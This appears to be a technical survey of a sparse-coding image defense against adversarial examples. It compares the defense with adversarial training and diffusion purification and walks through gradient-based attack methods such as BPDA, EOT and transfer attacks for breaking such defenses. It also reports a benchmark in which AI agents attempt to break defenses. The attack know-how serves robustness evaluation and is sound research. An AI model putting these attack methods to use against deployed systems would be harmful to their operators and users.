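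Without a defense, one-step FGSM at size 0.04 is much weaker than the three iterative attacks, but with the STL it is the strongest of the four, which is unusual. The checklist in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) includes verifying that iterative attacks outperform single-step ones, because if they don't, the attacks may not be working properly. Here, the iterative attacks probably fit the original network so closely that their perturbations lose much of their effect on a different system.

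The size of the perturbations may also matter. DeepFool and CW search for the smallest perturbation that changes the network's label, and Sun and colleagues describe their examples as "slightly perturbed", so many may be well below the limit of 0.04. Such an image lies just across the original network's boundary between two labels, and almost any change to the image or the network could restore the correct label. Guo and colleagues and the D3 researchers avoided this problem by scaling perturbations up to a set size.

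On ImageNet-10, again with retrained classifiers, the results depend on resolution.

| Defense | 64 pixels: clean | FGSM 0.08 | CW | 128 pixels: clean | FGSM 0.08 | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.7% | 28.2% | 7.5% | 89.9% | 21.2% | 5.0% |
| Total-variation minimization | 75.6% | 60.0% | 71.9% | 85.7% | 73.0% | 81.0% |
| Quilting | 77.4% | 73.0% | 76.6% | 83.5% | 76.1% | 80.9% |
| Crop ensemble | 75.1% | 69.7% | 73.0% | 83.8% | 76.4% | 79.6% |
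| Pixel deflection | 82.5% | 66.3% | 78.1% | 86.0% | 67.4% | 82.6% |
| STL with clusters | 84.2% | 75.1% | 81.2% | 87.2% | 74.2% | 84.2% |

At 128 pixels, quilting and the crop ensemble beat the STL by about two points under the larger FGSM perturbation, but the STL led both by about four points when Sun and colleagues halved the perturbation's size. Quilting builds its output entirely from clean patches, so a stronger perturbation can only change which patches it selects. This removes detail from every image but limits the damage from a strong attack. Guo and colleagues likewise found that quilting's accuracy hardly fell as attacks became stronger.

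With unchanged classifiers, the STL had the highest accuracy under the larger FGSM perturbation on every dataset. Its lead on ImageNet-10 was 12 percentage points at 64 pixels and one point at 128 pixels. PixelDefend was more accurate than the STL under BIM on CIFAR-10 (77.3% vs. 75.3%). On clean CIFAR-10 images, MagNet's accuracy was 90.4%, compared with 83.6% for the STL.

### Results on the full ImageNet

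The ImageNet test uses ResNet-50 and perturbations with an average relative size of 0.06. D3's results in the table come from its inventors, because Sun and colleagues leave out D3's accuracy under CW. For the crop ensemble under CW, the table lists Guo and colleagues' own figure of 65.3%, but Sun and colleagues print 63.5%.

| Defense | Clean | FGSM | DeepFool | CW | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
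| None | 76.1% | 10.7% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 13.3% |
| Quilting | 70.1% | 65.5% | 65.2% | 64.1% | – |
| Crop ensemble | 72.1% | 66.7% | 67.1% | 65.3% | – |
| D3, 40,000 patches, 5 steps | 71.8% | 68.6% | 63.1% | 63.3% | 71.5% |
| D3, 10,000 patches, 4 steps | 69.0% | 67.1% | 64.8% | 65.0% | 68.9% |
| Pixel deflection | 71.9% | 63.7% | 63.8% | 64.3% | 66.7% |
| STL with clusters | 72.1% | 69.3% | 68.5% | 67.7% | 71.2% |

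The STL lowers clean accuracy by 4 points and raises accuracy under CW from 1.9% to 67.7%. It is the best of these methods under FGSM, DeepFool and CW, and slightly behind the larger version of D3 under universal perturbations. The STL's lead under CW shrinks from 3.4 points to 2.4 with the corrected figure for the crop ensemble.

Even that lead is hard to attribute to the STL. The figures for quilting, the crop ensemble and D3 match those in the original papers, so Sun and colleagues seem to have copied them. If so, each group trained its own networks and computed its own attacks. The choice of network can matter more than the choice of defense. When Guo and colleagues put their crop ensemble in front of Inception-v4 instead of ResNet-50, accuracy under CW rose from 65.3% to 70.5%. Inception-v4 was also more accurate on clean images, and the attacker had computed the perturbations on ResNet-50.

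### Comparison with FGSM-based adversarial training

Sun and colleagues also compared the STL with VGG-16 networks that they trained on FGSM perturbations of relative size 0.08.

| Attack | CIFAR-10: adversarial training | CIFAR-10: STL | ImageNet-10: adversarial training | ImageNet-10: STL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.6% | 90.1% | 83.6% | 84.2% |
| FGSM 0.04 | 90.8% | 87.2% | 82.6% | 80.4% |
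| FGSM 0.08 | 88.9% | 85.7% | 79.8% | 75.1% |
| FGSM 0.12 | 85.6% | 82.6% | 75.2% | 70.2% |
| FGSM 0.20 | 77.3% | 76.3% | 65.8% | 64.7% |
| Universal 0.08 | 82.8% | 86.4% | 67.2% | 77.2% |

Adversarial training did better than the STL against FGSM at every perturbation size, including sizes not used in training, but the STL did better against universal perturbations, by 3.6 points on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet-10. Sun and colleagues conclude that the STL works better against unknown attacks, but this comparison includes only one attack other than FGSM.

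Guo and colleagues provide more evidence that training on FGSM generalizes poorly. A network trained on FGSM examples from several models had 69.2% accuracy under FGSM, but only 5.1% under its iterative version and 1.8% under DeepFool. Quilting had 33.2% and 34.5% accuracy under the last two attacks, but the comparison favors it. As Guo and colleagues acknowledge, the attacker knew everything about the adversarially trained network but did not account for the quilting transformation. The results are also weak evidence about networks trained against PGD, a much stronger attack than FGSM.

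### Deep sparse coding

Classifiers that read a sparse code directly provide a second line of evidence. In *Classifiers Based on Deep Sparse Coding Architectures are Robust*, Springer, Strauss and colleagues (2018) tested a network with several layers of sparse codes computed by LCA. Each layer's code is fitted to reconstruct the layer below, and feedback from higher layers favors low-level codes that fit the overall interpretation. The network had learned from pictures of faces together with images of the people's names. A linear classifier used the top layer's code to decide whether a face was that of the actor Halle Berry.

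For comparison, the researchers took five standard networks trained on ImageNet and adapted them to the same task. They used an iterative version of FGSM to compute perturbations on one of these, DenseNet121, and gave the altered images to all the models. The test set had 150 faces, half of them Berry's. The other four standard networks were significantly less accurate on the altered images than on clean images or images with random noise, while the sparse coding model's accuracy hardly changed.

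Springer and colleagues also measured how much the attack changed the activations in each model's last hidden layer, relative to the units' usual variation. The shift was 0.05 for the sparse coding model and between 0.08 and 0.68 for the four standard networks. The label can change even when the average shift is small. InceptionV3's activations shifted by 0.08 under attack and equally far under random noise, but it lost accuracy only under attack.

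The experiment doesn't show that sparsity was responsible. All five standard networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so they probably shared features that the sparse coding model lacked. A standard network trained from scratch on the same faces and names would have been a useful control. Springer and colleagues also estimated the sparse coding model's own gradient by changing one pixel at a time, and attacks based on that estimate worked. The model therefore has adversarial examples that the perturbations from DenseNet121 did not produce.

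### What transferred attacks measure

The results of all these tests depend on how similar the attacked system is to the one on which the attacker computed the perturbation. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) warns that a defended model can look robust merely because its weaknesses differ from those of the original model. Adding the STL and retraining the classifier both make the systems less alike, so accuracy can rise even if the new system has as many weaknesses. When attackers use full knowledge of the defense, accuracy with the STL on ImageNet falls to 1%.

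A defense that works against one uninformed attack may not work against another. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *On the Limitation of MagNet Defense against $L_1$-based Adversarial Examples*, added a penalty on the sum of absolute pixel changes to the CW attack. They minimized the new objective with ISTA, whose soft threshold concentrates the perturbation on the pixels that matter most. The attacker knew nothing about MagNet. On CIFAR-10, CW got past MagNet on 52% of images and the new attack on about 80%. On handwritten digits, the rates were 10% for CW and 90% for the new attack.

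Part of this increase comes from larger perturbations, whose average L2 length on CIFAR-10 rose from 0.126 to 0.805. For the image of length 27.7 in the first section, a perturbation of length 0.805 has a relative size of 0.029, which is still within the limit of 0.04 that Sun and colleagues set. They did not test the STL against an attack of this kind.

The STL tests also use too narrow a range of perturbation sizes to show where the defense fails. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends increasing the size until the attack always succeeds. In the comparison with adversarial training, Sun and colleagues stopped at a relative size of 0.20, where the STL still had 76% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Either the STL tolerates very large perturbations or, more plausibly, FGSM perturbations computed on another network are a weak attack on it.

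Transferred attacks are still a realistic threat, because someone who wants to fool an online service may have no access to its model and may reuse perturbations computed on a public one. The results suggest that the STL with a retrained classifier would stop most of these attacks while lowering clean accuracy by 2 to 4 points. A low score would also have been informative, since a defense that fails against these attacks would fail against attacks designed with knowledge of it.

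But an attacker without access to the defended system can choose a better stand-in than an ordinary classifier. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) studied attacks computed on one defended system and submitted to another without being adapted to it. Perturbations computed on systems with weak image cleaning transferred poorly to systems with stronger cleaning based on diffusion models, a type of image generator. Perturbations transferred better when the two defenses had similar sensitivities. For the STL, a natural stand-in would be a second STL with its own filters and retrained classifier. Sun and colleagues did not try this, and Springer and colleagues left open whether perturbations transfer between separately trained deep sparse coding models.

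## Testing with attacks that know the defense

An informed attacker who uses gradients has to follow them through the STL as well as the classifier. If $g$ is the gradient of the classifier's loss at the rebuilt image $T(x)$, the chain rule gives the gradient for the whole system:

$$\nabla_x L(T(x)) = J^\top g .$$

The matrix $J$ holds the derivative of every rebuilt value with respect to every input value. The attacker can get $g$ from the classifier in the usual way, and so only has to find $J$ or a good substitute for it.

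### Obfuscated gradients and BPDA

Some defenses withstand gradient attacks only because $J$ is missing or misleading. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, call this effect obfuscated gradients. They found three causes and developed an attack for each:

- Steps such as rounding have no useful derivative. The attacker replaces them with a smooth stand-in when computing the gradient, a technique called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA).
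- A randomized defense has a different gradient each time it runs. The attacker averages the gradient over many runs, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT).
- A long chain of computations can make the gradient shrink toward zero or grow out of control. The attacker writes the image as a smooth function of other variables, chosen so that the defense leaves the image unchanged, and searches over those variables instead.

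BPDA uses the stand-in only for the gradient and runs the real defense to compute the output. Most defenses that clean images return a picture close to the input, so the simplest stand-in is the identity function, which returns its input unchanged. This amounts to using $g$ in place of $J^\top g$. Applied to the STL, the attack repeats three operations:

1. Rebuild the current image with the real solver to get $T(x)$.
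2. Compute the classifier's gradient $g$ at $T(x)$.
3. Move $x$ a small step along $g$ and return it to the permitted set.

Each gradient is slightly wrong, but over many steps the attack usually still succeeds. Seven of the nine defenses accepted at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2018 relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye and colleagues broke six of these completely and one partly. Two of the six were total-variation minimization and quilting, and the attacks reduced their ImageNet accuracy to 0% with perturbations of relative L2 size 0.01. Quilting had kept about 65% accuracy against perturbations six times as large from attacks that did not know the defense. BPDA reduced PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from a reported 46% to 9%, with an L-infinity limit of 0.031.

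Athalye and colleagues also list four signs that a defense obfuscates its gradients:

- One-step attacks do more damage than iterative ones.
- Attacks without access to the model do more damage than attacks with full access.
- Attacks with no limit on size fail on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient attacks find none.

### Whether the STL hides its gradient

Sun and colleagues give two reasons why the STL should withstand gradient-based attacks. The first is that its smooth filters remove high-frequency perturbations. The second is gradient obfuscation. They expect its gradient to be hard to obtain because its output solves a non-convex optimization problem. They also call the STL non-differentiable.

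With fixed filters, the problem is convex, and $T$ has a derivative almost everywhere. By the earlier formula, a small change $\eta$ in the input changes the output by $P\eta$, where $P$ is the projection onto the subspace of the active filters, so $J=P$ and the exact gradient is $Pg$. The derivative is undefined only where an entry is about to switch on or off. Ordinary neural networks have similar kinks, which do not stop gradient attacks.

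The formula holds for the six-sample signal $x=(0,3,3,0,0,0)$, with the filter $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $\lambda=0.2$. Raising the second sample from 3 to 3.1 raises the second and third samples of $T(x)$ by 0.05 each, matching the projection. Raising the first sample from 0 to 0.05 does not change $T(x)$.

For a real image, an attacker can compute $Pg$ in two ways. The attacker can find the combination of active filters closest to $g$, which means solving 300 equations if 300 filters are active. Or the attacker can unroll the solver, treating each ISTA or FISTA step as a layer of a neural network and using standard software to differentiate through all of them. The soft threshold has a derivative of 1 for entries it leaves nonzero and 0 for the rest. Dai and colleagues built SDNet from differentiable layers of this kind because training the filters requires the same gradients. Unrolling would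 work even if the problem were non-convex, since the attacker only needs to differentiate the steps the program runs.

One step in the full version of the STL, the vote that assigns an image to a cluster, has no useful derivative. Within a cluster, however, the dictionary is fixed and the gradient is exact.

Attacking the STL therefore does not require BPDA with the identity as a stand-in, and this form of BPDA can also be weak. Suppose the classifier computes a linear score with weights $w=(1,-1,2,-1,1,-1)$, and the attacker may change each sample by at most 0.1 to raise the score. The table compares three attacks.

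| Attack | Gradient used | Perturbation | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the classifier without the STL | $w$ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0.7 |
| On the STL, with BPDA | $w$ | (0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1, 0.1, −0.1) | 0 |
| On the STL, with the exact gradient | $Pw=(0,\,0.5,\,0.5,\,0,\,0,\,0)$ | (0, 0.1, 0.1, 0, 0, 0) | 0.1 |

BPDA produces the alternating perturbation, which the STL removes completely, while the exact gradient produces the aligned one, which survives in full. The rebuilt signal is close to the input, but the derivative is far from the identity because the STL passes on changes in only one of six directions. More BPDA steps would not help here, since a linear score has the same gradient everywhere. In a deep network the gradient changes from step to step, so BPDA should do better there. Still, an STL that withstands BPDA may fail against an attack that uses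 $Pg$.

### The informed tests by Sun and colleagues

Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their defense is highly susceptible to attacks that know about it, especially on ImageNet. Its ImageNet accuracy is 1% under BPDA, compared with 67.7% under the CW attack, which does not know the defense. They write that they used the same settings in which two other defenses had fallen to 0% accuracy. Athalye and colleagues tested one of those defenses at a relative L2 perturbation size of 0.01 and the other at an L-infinity limit of 0.031, so it is unclear which limit Sun and colleagues used for the STL.

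Under BPDA on CIFAR-10, with VGG-16 and an L-infinity limit of 0.031, the STL has an accuracy of 38% with a single dictionary and 42% with clusters. MagNet, the best of the other defenses listed, has 10%. Sun and colleagues conclude that the STL is much more robust on this dataset than other defenses with obfuscated gradients. However, four of the five figures for other defenses match those of Athalye and colleagues, who used a different network, so the results are not directly comparable.

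Both STL results also carry a star, which according to the caption marks defenses that "propose combining adversarial training". Sun and colleagues may have tested the STL with an adversarially trained classifier. Or they may have copied the convention of Athalye and colleagues, who starred defenses whose inventors had combined them with adversarial training, but reported the accuracy of the defense alone.

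Two further attacks, from a supplement by Sun and colleagues, help decide between these readings. In one, the attacker knows the dictionary and applies FGSM within the quasi-natural image space at a relative size of 0.08. Accuracy on CIFAR-10 is then 62.5% with the STL, compared with 85.7% under ordinary FGSM of the same size. Without a defense, it is 50.2%, compared with 58.2% under ordinary FGSM. Perturbations that the filters can represent were thus more harmful even to an undefended classifier, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that attacks work by leaving the quasi-natural image space.

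In the other attack, the attacker changes the entries of the sparse code and builds the image from the altered code. FGSM at a size of 0.04 lowers accuracy to 25.2%, apparently with the STL in place. Combining the STL with adversarial training raises it to 56.3%. Sun and colleagues do not say whether 0.04 limits the change to the code or to the image.

If the limit applies to the image, this attack has a smaller budget than the BPDA test. An L-infinity limit of 0.031 allows a perturbation with a relative size of about 0.06 for the CIFAR-10 image in the first section. Yet a single FGSM step on the code left 25% accuracy, while BPDA left 38% to 42%. Either the BPDA results include adversarial training, or the BPDA attack was far from the strongest possible. Either way, they are not evidence that the STL alone keeps about 40% accuracy against a well-designed attack. Both supplementary attacks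 take only one step, so iterative versions would probably reduce accuracy further.

If the starred results do include adversarial training, they should be compared with adversarial training without the STL. For this, Athalye and colleagues report 47% at the same limit in their summary table and 50% in a figure caption. Their figures are for a wide ResNet, which has many more filters per layer than an ordinary ResNet, whereas Sun and colleagues used VGG-16. The different network could easily account for a gap of 5 to 9 points, so the results do not prove that the STL reduces robustness, but they also give no reason to think that it adds any. Settling the question would require training the same VGG-16 adversarially without the STL and testing it at the same limit.

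Other defenses have added no robustness in such a test, or have reduced it. Combining PixelDefend with adversarial training gave no more robustness than adversarial training alone. Thermometer encoding, which replaces each pixel value with a row of zeros and ones, had a reported accuracy of 80% when combined with adversarial training, but BPDA reduced this to 30%. The network had been trained against a weak attack, so it had not learned to resist a stronger one.

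### LCANets

*LCANets* (2022) describes image and video classifiers whose first layer computes a sparse code with LCA. This layer passes its code directly to the rest of the network, as SDNet's does, instead of reconstructing the image. The networks were about as accurate as standard ones on clean data and significantly more accurate on corrupted images.

The paper also reports attacks with full knowledge of the sparse layer and calls them the first on a sparse coding layer in a convolutional network. In conference slides on *LCANets*, Teti writes that attackers in earlier work, including that of Sun and colleagues, had little or no knowledge of the sparse layer. That is true of most of Sun and colleagues' tests, but they also ran a few informed attacks.

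The slides compare four versions of ResNet-50 on UCF-101, a collection of video clips of human actions: a standard network, one with an LCA layer, one with a first layer modeled on the visual cortex, and one with adversarial training. The LCA version was competitive with the others against an attack that uses only the network's outputs, but it was not robust against PGD with full access. The paper concludes that sparse coding layers are "not very robust to white-box attacks", contrary to earlier hypotheses.

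The bent surfaces that Paiton and colleagues found in LCA evidently do not stop an attacker who can follow the gradient through the layer, which limits what their geometric results imply.

Adding an LCA layer to an adversarially trained network significantly increased its robustness to both corruptions and attacks on CIFAR-10. This is the most favorable result for sparse coding among these tests, because the layer improved on adversarial training itself. The result may not carry over to the STL, which passes on a rebuilt image, while the LCA layer passes on its code.

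In *LCANets++*, Dibbo, Moore and colleagues (2023) used LCA in several layers of an audio classifier. They report that this classifier withstood informed FGSM attacks better than one with LCA only in the first layer.

### A front end that keeps only signs

In the STL, a perturbation survives if it makes an active code entry slightly larger or smaller. Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues (2021), in *Sparse Coding Frontend for Robust Neural Networks*, try to prevent this by discarding the sizes of the entries. Their method uses overlapping patches of 4 by 4 pixels and a dictionary of 500 atoms learned from clean CIFAR-10 images:

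1. Compute the inner product of each patch with every atom.
2. Keep the 15 inner products with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero.
3. Set an inner product to zero if its absolute value is below $3\epsilon\|d\|_1$, where $\epsilon$ is the L-infinity limit the defense is designed for and $\|d\|_1$ is the sum of the atom's absolute values.
4. Replace each remaining inner product by its sign times $\|d\|_1$.

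A small network turns these values into an array the size of the original image, and a ResNet-32 classifies it. The two networks train together on clean images. Unlike CSC, the method does not solve an optimization problem for each input.

In the six-sample signal, the defense removes the aligned perturbation, as intended. For the filter $(1,1)/\sqrt2$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the sum $\|d\|_1$ is 1.414 and the threshold is 0.424. The perturbation raises the inner product at position 2 from 4.243 to 4.384. Both values are far above the threshold, so the code entry is 1.414 either way.

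An attacker within the limit can change any inner product by at most $\epsilon\|d\|_1$, here 0.141, so the attacker cannot reverse the sign of a nonzero entry. But the attacker can switch entries on or off if their inner products lie between 0.283 and 0.566, and can change which 15 are the largest. In *Structural Defense Techniques in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Bakiskan (2022) proves for a related design that rounding removes every permitted perturbation if the inner products of clean images fall into clusters more than $2\epsilon\|d\|_1$ apart. Rounding worked fairly well for handwritten digits, but CIFAR-10 patches vary so much that most values lie too close to a threshold.

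The next table compares the front end with two kinds of adversarial training on CIFAR-10. All use ResNet-32 and are tested under informed PGD. TRADES is a version of adversarial training that explicitly balances clean accuracy against robustness.

| Defense | Clean | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.6 | L1, 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training | 79.4% | 43.3% | 52.1% | 20.0% |
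| TRADES | 75.2% | 45.8% | 51.4% | 21.2% |
| Sparse front end | 85.5% | 37.3% | 60.5% | 47.1% |

The front end has the best accuracy on clean images and against perturbations with limited L2 norm or limited L1 norm (the sum of absolute changes). It trails adversarial training by 6 points under the L-infinity attack. Adversarial training used only L-infinity perturbations, so the last two columns test those networks on types of attack they were not trained on. Training on L2 or L1 perturbations would probably narrow or close the gaps in those columns.

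Bakiskan and colleagues put considerable effort into attacking their own defense. They used BPDA because the signs have no useful derivative, and substituted a smooth curve, which worked better than the identity. They also let the gradient pass through the 30 largest inner products instead of the 15 that the defense keeps. The number of random starting points mattered most. Accuracy was 57.1% with one start and 1,000 steps, 46.9% with 10 starts of 40 steps each, and 38.4% with 100 starts of 40 steps each. The search often gets stuck, so 1,000 starts might have lowered accuracy further.

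The ZOO attack estimates the gradient by changing one pixel at a time instead of computing it directly. It fooled the adversarially trained networks on every image but fooled the network with the front end on only 7%. A slight change to one pixel almost never changes a sign in the front end, so the estimated gradient is usually zero. Bakiskan and colleagues accept that the low success rate does not show that the defense is secure.

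An attack that knows the defense can still greatly overstate its robustness, as tests of their earlier version show. That version, described in *A Neuro-Inspired Autoencoding Defense Against Adversarial Perturbations* (Bakiskan, Cekic and colleagues, 2020), keeps the 50 largest inner products, drops 95% of those at random, and averages the classifier's predictions over ten runs. Under PGD with EOT and a smooth stand-in, it kept 61.3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, far more than adversarial training did. The researchers then built a second system with the same dictionary, but trained its decoder to reproduce the image instead of helping the classifier. Perturbations computed on that system reduced the original's accuracy to 39.5%.

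An attack transferred from another model did more damage than an attack on the defense itself, which is one of the four warning signs. The gap was even larger when Bakiskan and colleagues removed the random dropping, with 76.6% accuracy under the direct attack and 34.7% under the transferred one. If they had relied on the direct attack alone, they would have chosen the less robust design.

Bakiskan's dissertation repeats the main figures for both versions and calls for more research on attacks adapted to new defenses. All these figures come from the designers, so they are best read as upper limits on the accuracy that would remain after an attack by a determined outsider.

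### What a convincing test of the STL needs

The attacker should compute the exact gradient through the solver and use it in PGD with many steps and many starting points. The attacker can easily check the gradient by changing the image slightly in a random direction and comparing the actual change in the loss with the change the gradient predicts. If the defense stops its solver after a fixed number of iterations, the attack should differentiate through that same number, because the derivative of an unfinished run differs from that of $P$. The attacker should also try BPDA, because an inexact gradient sometimes moves the search past points where the exact gradient makes no progress.

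Cluster assignment needs its own attack. CIFAR-10 has only 4 clusters and ImageNet 10, so the attacker can try each in turn, fixing that cluster's dictionary and adding a loss term that draws the image's autoencoder features toward the cluster's center. The attacker then runs each resulting image through the complete system, including the real vote, and keeps any that it misclassifies. An evaluation should also report how often the attack changes the vote.

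The test should include attacks that do not use the defense's gradient, in case that gradient is misleading. Some of these attacks use only the predicted label, and others sample perturbations at random; Athalye and colleagues suggest 100,000 or more samples per image. Experience with the randomized front end is a reason to also include an attack transferred from a second system that shares the defense's filters. None of these attacks replaces the others. Because an attacker needs only one to work, robust accuracy should be measured as the share of images on which every attack fails. If two attacks each leave 60% accuracy but succeed on entirely different images, accuracy against both is 20%.

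Sun and colleagues tested the STL against BPDA at only one perturbation size per dataset. A test should also increase the size until accuracy reaches zero. With no limit on the perturbation, the attacker can replace the picture with one from another class, so an attack that still fails on some images is not working properly. Bakiskan and colleagues ran this check, and their defense's accuracy fell to zero.

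A matched baseline shows how much of the robustness is due to the STL. It requires four systems built on the same network: ordinary and adversarial training, each with and without the STL. Each system should be attacked with perturbations computed against it, with the same budget and equal effort. For the adversarially trained system with the STL, the attacks used in training must also be computed through the solver, or the network will learn to resist perturbations that the STL would have removed.

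An attack with 40 steps and 100 starting points needs 40 million runs of the solver to test 10,000 images. At a tenth of a second per run, that takes 46 days on one processor, or about five days for 1,000 images. Athalye and colleagues point out that a defense is not more robust just because attacking it takes ten times as long.

Designing adaptive attacks may become partly automatic. Tramèr and colleagues argued in 2020 that it cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have beaten all thirteen of the defenses they broke. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tests whether AI agents can do this work. Each agent receives the paper that describes a defense and the code that implements it, and must produce images that fool the defense. The benchmark has 51 implementations from research projects and 24 that experts rewrote as clean exercises.

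An agent based on the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 75% of the exercises but only 13% of the real implementations. The agent that did best on the real implementations broke 21% of them and 54% of the exercises. Giving the agents a published attack on the defense did not significantly improve their results. Much of the difficulty therefore lay in working with untidy research code. These agents date from early 2025, and newer models are much better at long programming tasks, so the figures are a poor guide to what agents can do now.

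An automated attack that succeeds is useful evidence, because anyone can check the accuracy on the images it produces. Carlini and colleagues caution that success is evidence only against the implementation tested, which may be simpler than the original or badly tuned. An automated attack that fails proves little. Either kind of test requires code that runs. Carlini and colleagues could reproduce the defenses in only 46 of 211 papers with published code, mostly because of outdated software libraries and missing instructions. A reproducible release of the STL would have to include the filters, the autoencoder, the cluster assignments, the solver's settings and the retrained classifier.

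## Comparing it with adversarial training and diffusion purification

Since Sun and colleagues chose the defenses for their comparison in 2018, adversarial training has become much better, and the best-known methods for cleaning an input now use diffusion models. Randomized smoothing provides proofs of robustness as well as test results.

### Adversarial training since 2018

*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, ranks classifiers by their accuracy under AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, or under a stronger attack if someone has found one. On CIFAR-10 with an L-infinity limit of 8/255 (about 0.031), the best entry on the leaderboard, a very large wide ResNet trained with 300 million extra synthetic images, has 73.71% accuracy under attack and 93.68% on clean images. The entry for Mądry and colleagues' original method has 44.04% accuracy under attack. With an L2 limit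 of 0.5, the best accuracy under attack is 84.97%.

On ImageNet with an L-infinity limit of 4/255, the best network listed by Croce and colleagues has 59.68% accuracy under attack and 78.62% on clean images. Their list omits a larger network from *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024), which beat the previous record by 11.4 points. If that record was the 59.56% they list for a 2023 network, the larger network has about 71% accuracy under attack.

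These are still the reference values, because RobustBench's newest model dates from 2024 (Bunzel, 2026, *VanillaBench*). Bunzel gives higher figures for the most robust models, 75.28% on CIFAR-10 and 62.12% on ImageNet, but these come from AutoAttack alone. RobustBench lists the same two models at 73.10% and 58.92%.

Bunzel mainly examines the loss of clean accuracy. Compared with ordinarily trained networks of the same or a related architecture, the robust models lose an average of 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at the L-infinity limit, 3.5 points at the L2 limit and 8.5 points on ImageNet. Adversarial training can also reduce accuracy on image changes that the training didn't cover. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with heavy fog, an ordinary network had 74.4% accuracy and three adversarially trained ones had between 22.0% and 38.8%.

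RobustBench does not rank the STL or diffusion purification. It excludes defenses that contain an optimization loop or use randomness, because these often make gradient attacks harder without making the classifier much more robust.

### How diffusion purification works

A diffusion model learns to remove Gaussian noise from images. If it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, it generates a new picture. *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification* (2022) introduced DiffPure, which starts from the input image $x$ instead:

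1. Mix the image with random noise $\varepsilon$ to get $\sqrt{\alpha}\,x+\sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\varepsilon$, where a smaller $\alpha$ means more noise.
2. Run the diffusion model repeatedly, removing a little noise each time, until none is left.
3. Give the result to an ordinary classifier.

The added noise should hide the perturbation, and the diffusion model should then restore only what belongs in a natural image. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) often uses 100 noise steps out of a possible 1,000, which makes $\alpha$ about 0.90. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the noise then has a standard deviation of 0.17 relative to the image, five times the 8/255 by which an attacker may change each pixel.

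The noise hides the perturbation less well than this suggests. If the attacker changes every value of a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255, the perturbation has length 1.74, which is ten times the noise's standard deviation of 0.17 in the same direction. The defense therefore also needs a denoising network that is insensitive to the perturbation, and an attacker who knows the defense can search for a perturbation that does affect the network's output.

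### The same trade-off as in sparse reconstruction

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, describe purification as a search for an image $u$ that is both close to the input and plausible. With a squared distance, the problem is

$$\min_u\;\tfrac12\|u-x\|_2^2+\lambda R(u),$$

where $R$ is large for implausible images. The STL has exactly this form if $R(u)$ is the smallest sum of absolute code entries that produces $u$.

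Diffusion purification has nearly the same form. According to a formula in Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, an ideal diffusion purifier turns $x$ into $u$ with a probability proportional to

$$p(u)\,\exp\!\left(-\frac{\alpha\|u-x\|_2^2}{2(1-\alpha)}\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability density of natural images. Taking the negative logarithm and rescaling shows that the most probable output minimizes

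$$\tfrac12\|u-x\|_2^2+\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}\,\big(-\log p(u)\big).$$

The ratio $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$ thus corresponds to $\lambda$. It is about 0.11 for 100 noise steps and 0.52 for 200, but these values are not comparable with the STL's 0.2 because the penalties differ. A diffusion purifier also draws a random image from this distribution, whereas the STL always returns the minimizer. The STL's convex penalty guarantees that it never lengthens a perturbation, but diffusion purification has no such guarantee because $-\log p$ is not convex.

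Lee and Kim measured this trade-off by raising the number of noise steps from 30 to 300. Clean accuracy fell throughout, while accuracy under attack rose until about 200 steps and then fell. They also tested GDMP, a purifier that pulls its output toward the input to preserve detail. With a pull based on structural similarity, clean accuracy rose from 87.7% to 93.8%, but accuracy under attack fell from 38.4% to 6.9%. Accuracy under a different attack, BPDA, was about 75% in both cases, so testing with BPDA alone would not have revealed this drop.

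Wesego and Rooshenas try to ease the trade-off by combining two or three denoised versions of the image. The version with the most noise supplies the overall structure, and those with less noise restore the detail.

### How re-evaluations lowered the first results

Computing an exact gradient through a diffusion purifier takes a lot of memory because the attacker has to differentiate through every denoising step. The 2022 tests of DiffPure saved memory with the adjoint method, which computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation, so the gradient's accuracy depends on the numerical solver's. Lee and Kim instead differentiated directly through a purifier with fewer denoising steps. On CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.4% under PGD with adjoint gradients and 46.8% with Lee and Kim's.

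The BPDA attack had left accuracy at 81.5%. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* attributes such failures of the attack to its treating the purifier as the identity function when computing gradients. This approximation suits JPEG compression and blurring, but not a diffusion model that noticeably changes even clean images.

*Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) examined the role of randomness in DiffPure by giving the attacker the random values that the purifier would use. Accuracy then fell to 16.8%, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025). A real attacker could not know these values if the defender draws new ones each time, so 16.8% is a pessimistic estimate of accuracy under a real attack. But it suggests that DiffPure works largely because the attacker can't predict the random values, and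 much less because it removes the perturbation.

An attacker who can resubmit an image doesn't need those values. Suppose an attacked image fools the defense in 20% of runs. The defense then has an 80% chance of passing a single-run test, but only a $0.8^{10}$, or 11%, chance of withstanding ten submissions. Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) criticized single-run tests for this reason in *DiffHammer*. Kassis and colleagues also corrected errors in earlier gradient computations. When they counted an attack as successful if the defense failed in any of several runs, robust accuracy dropped below 17.19%.

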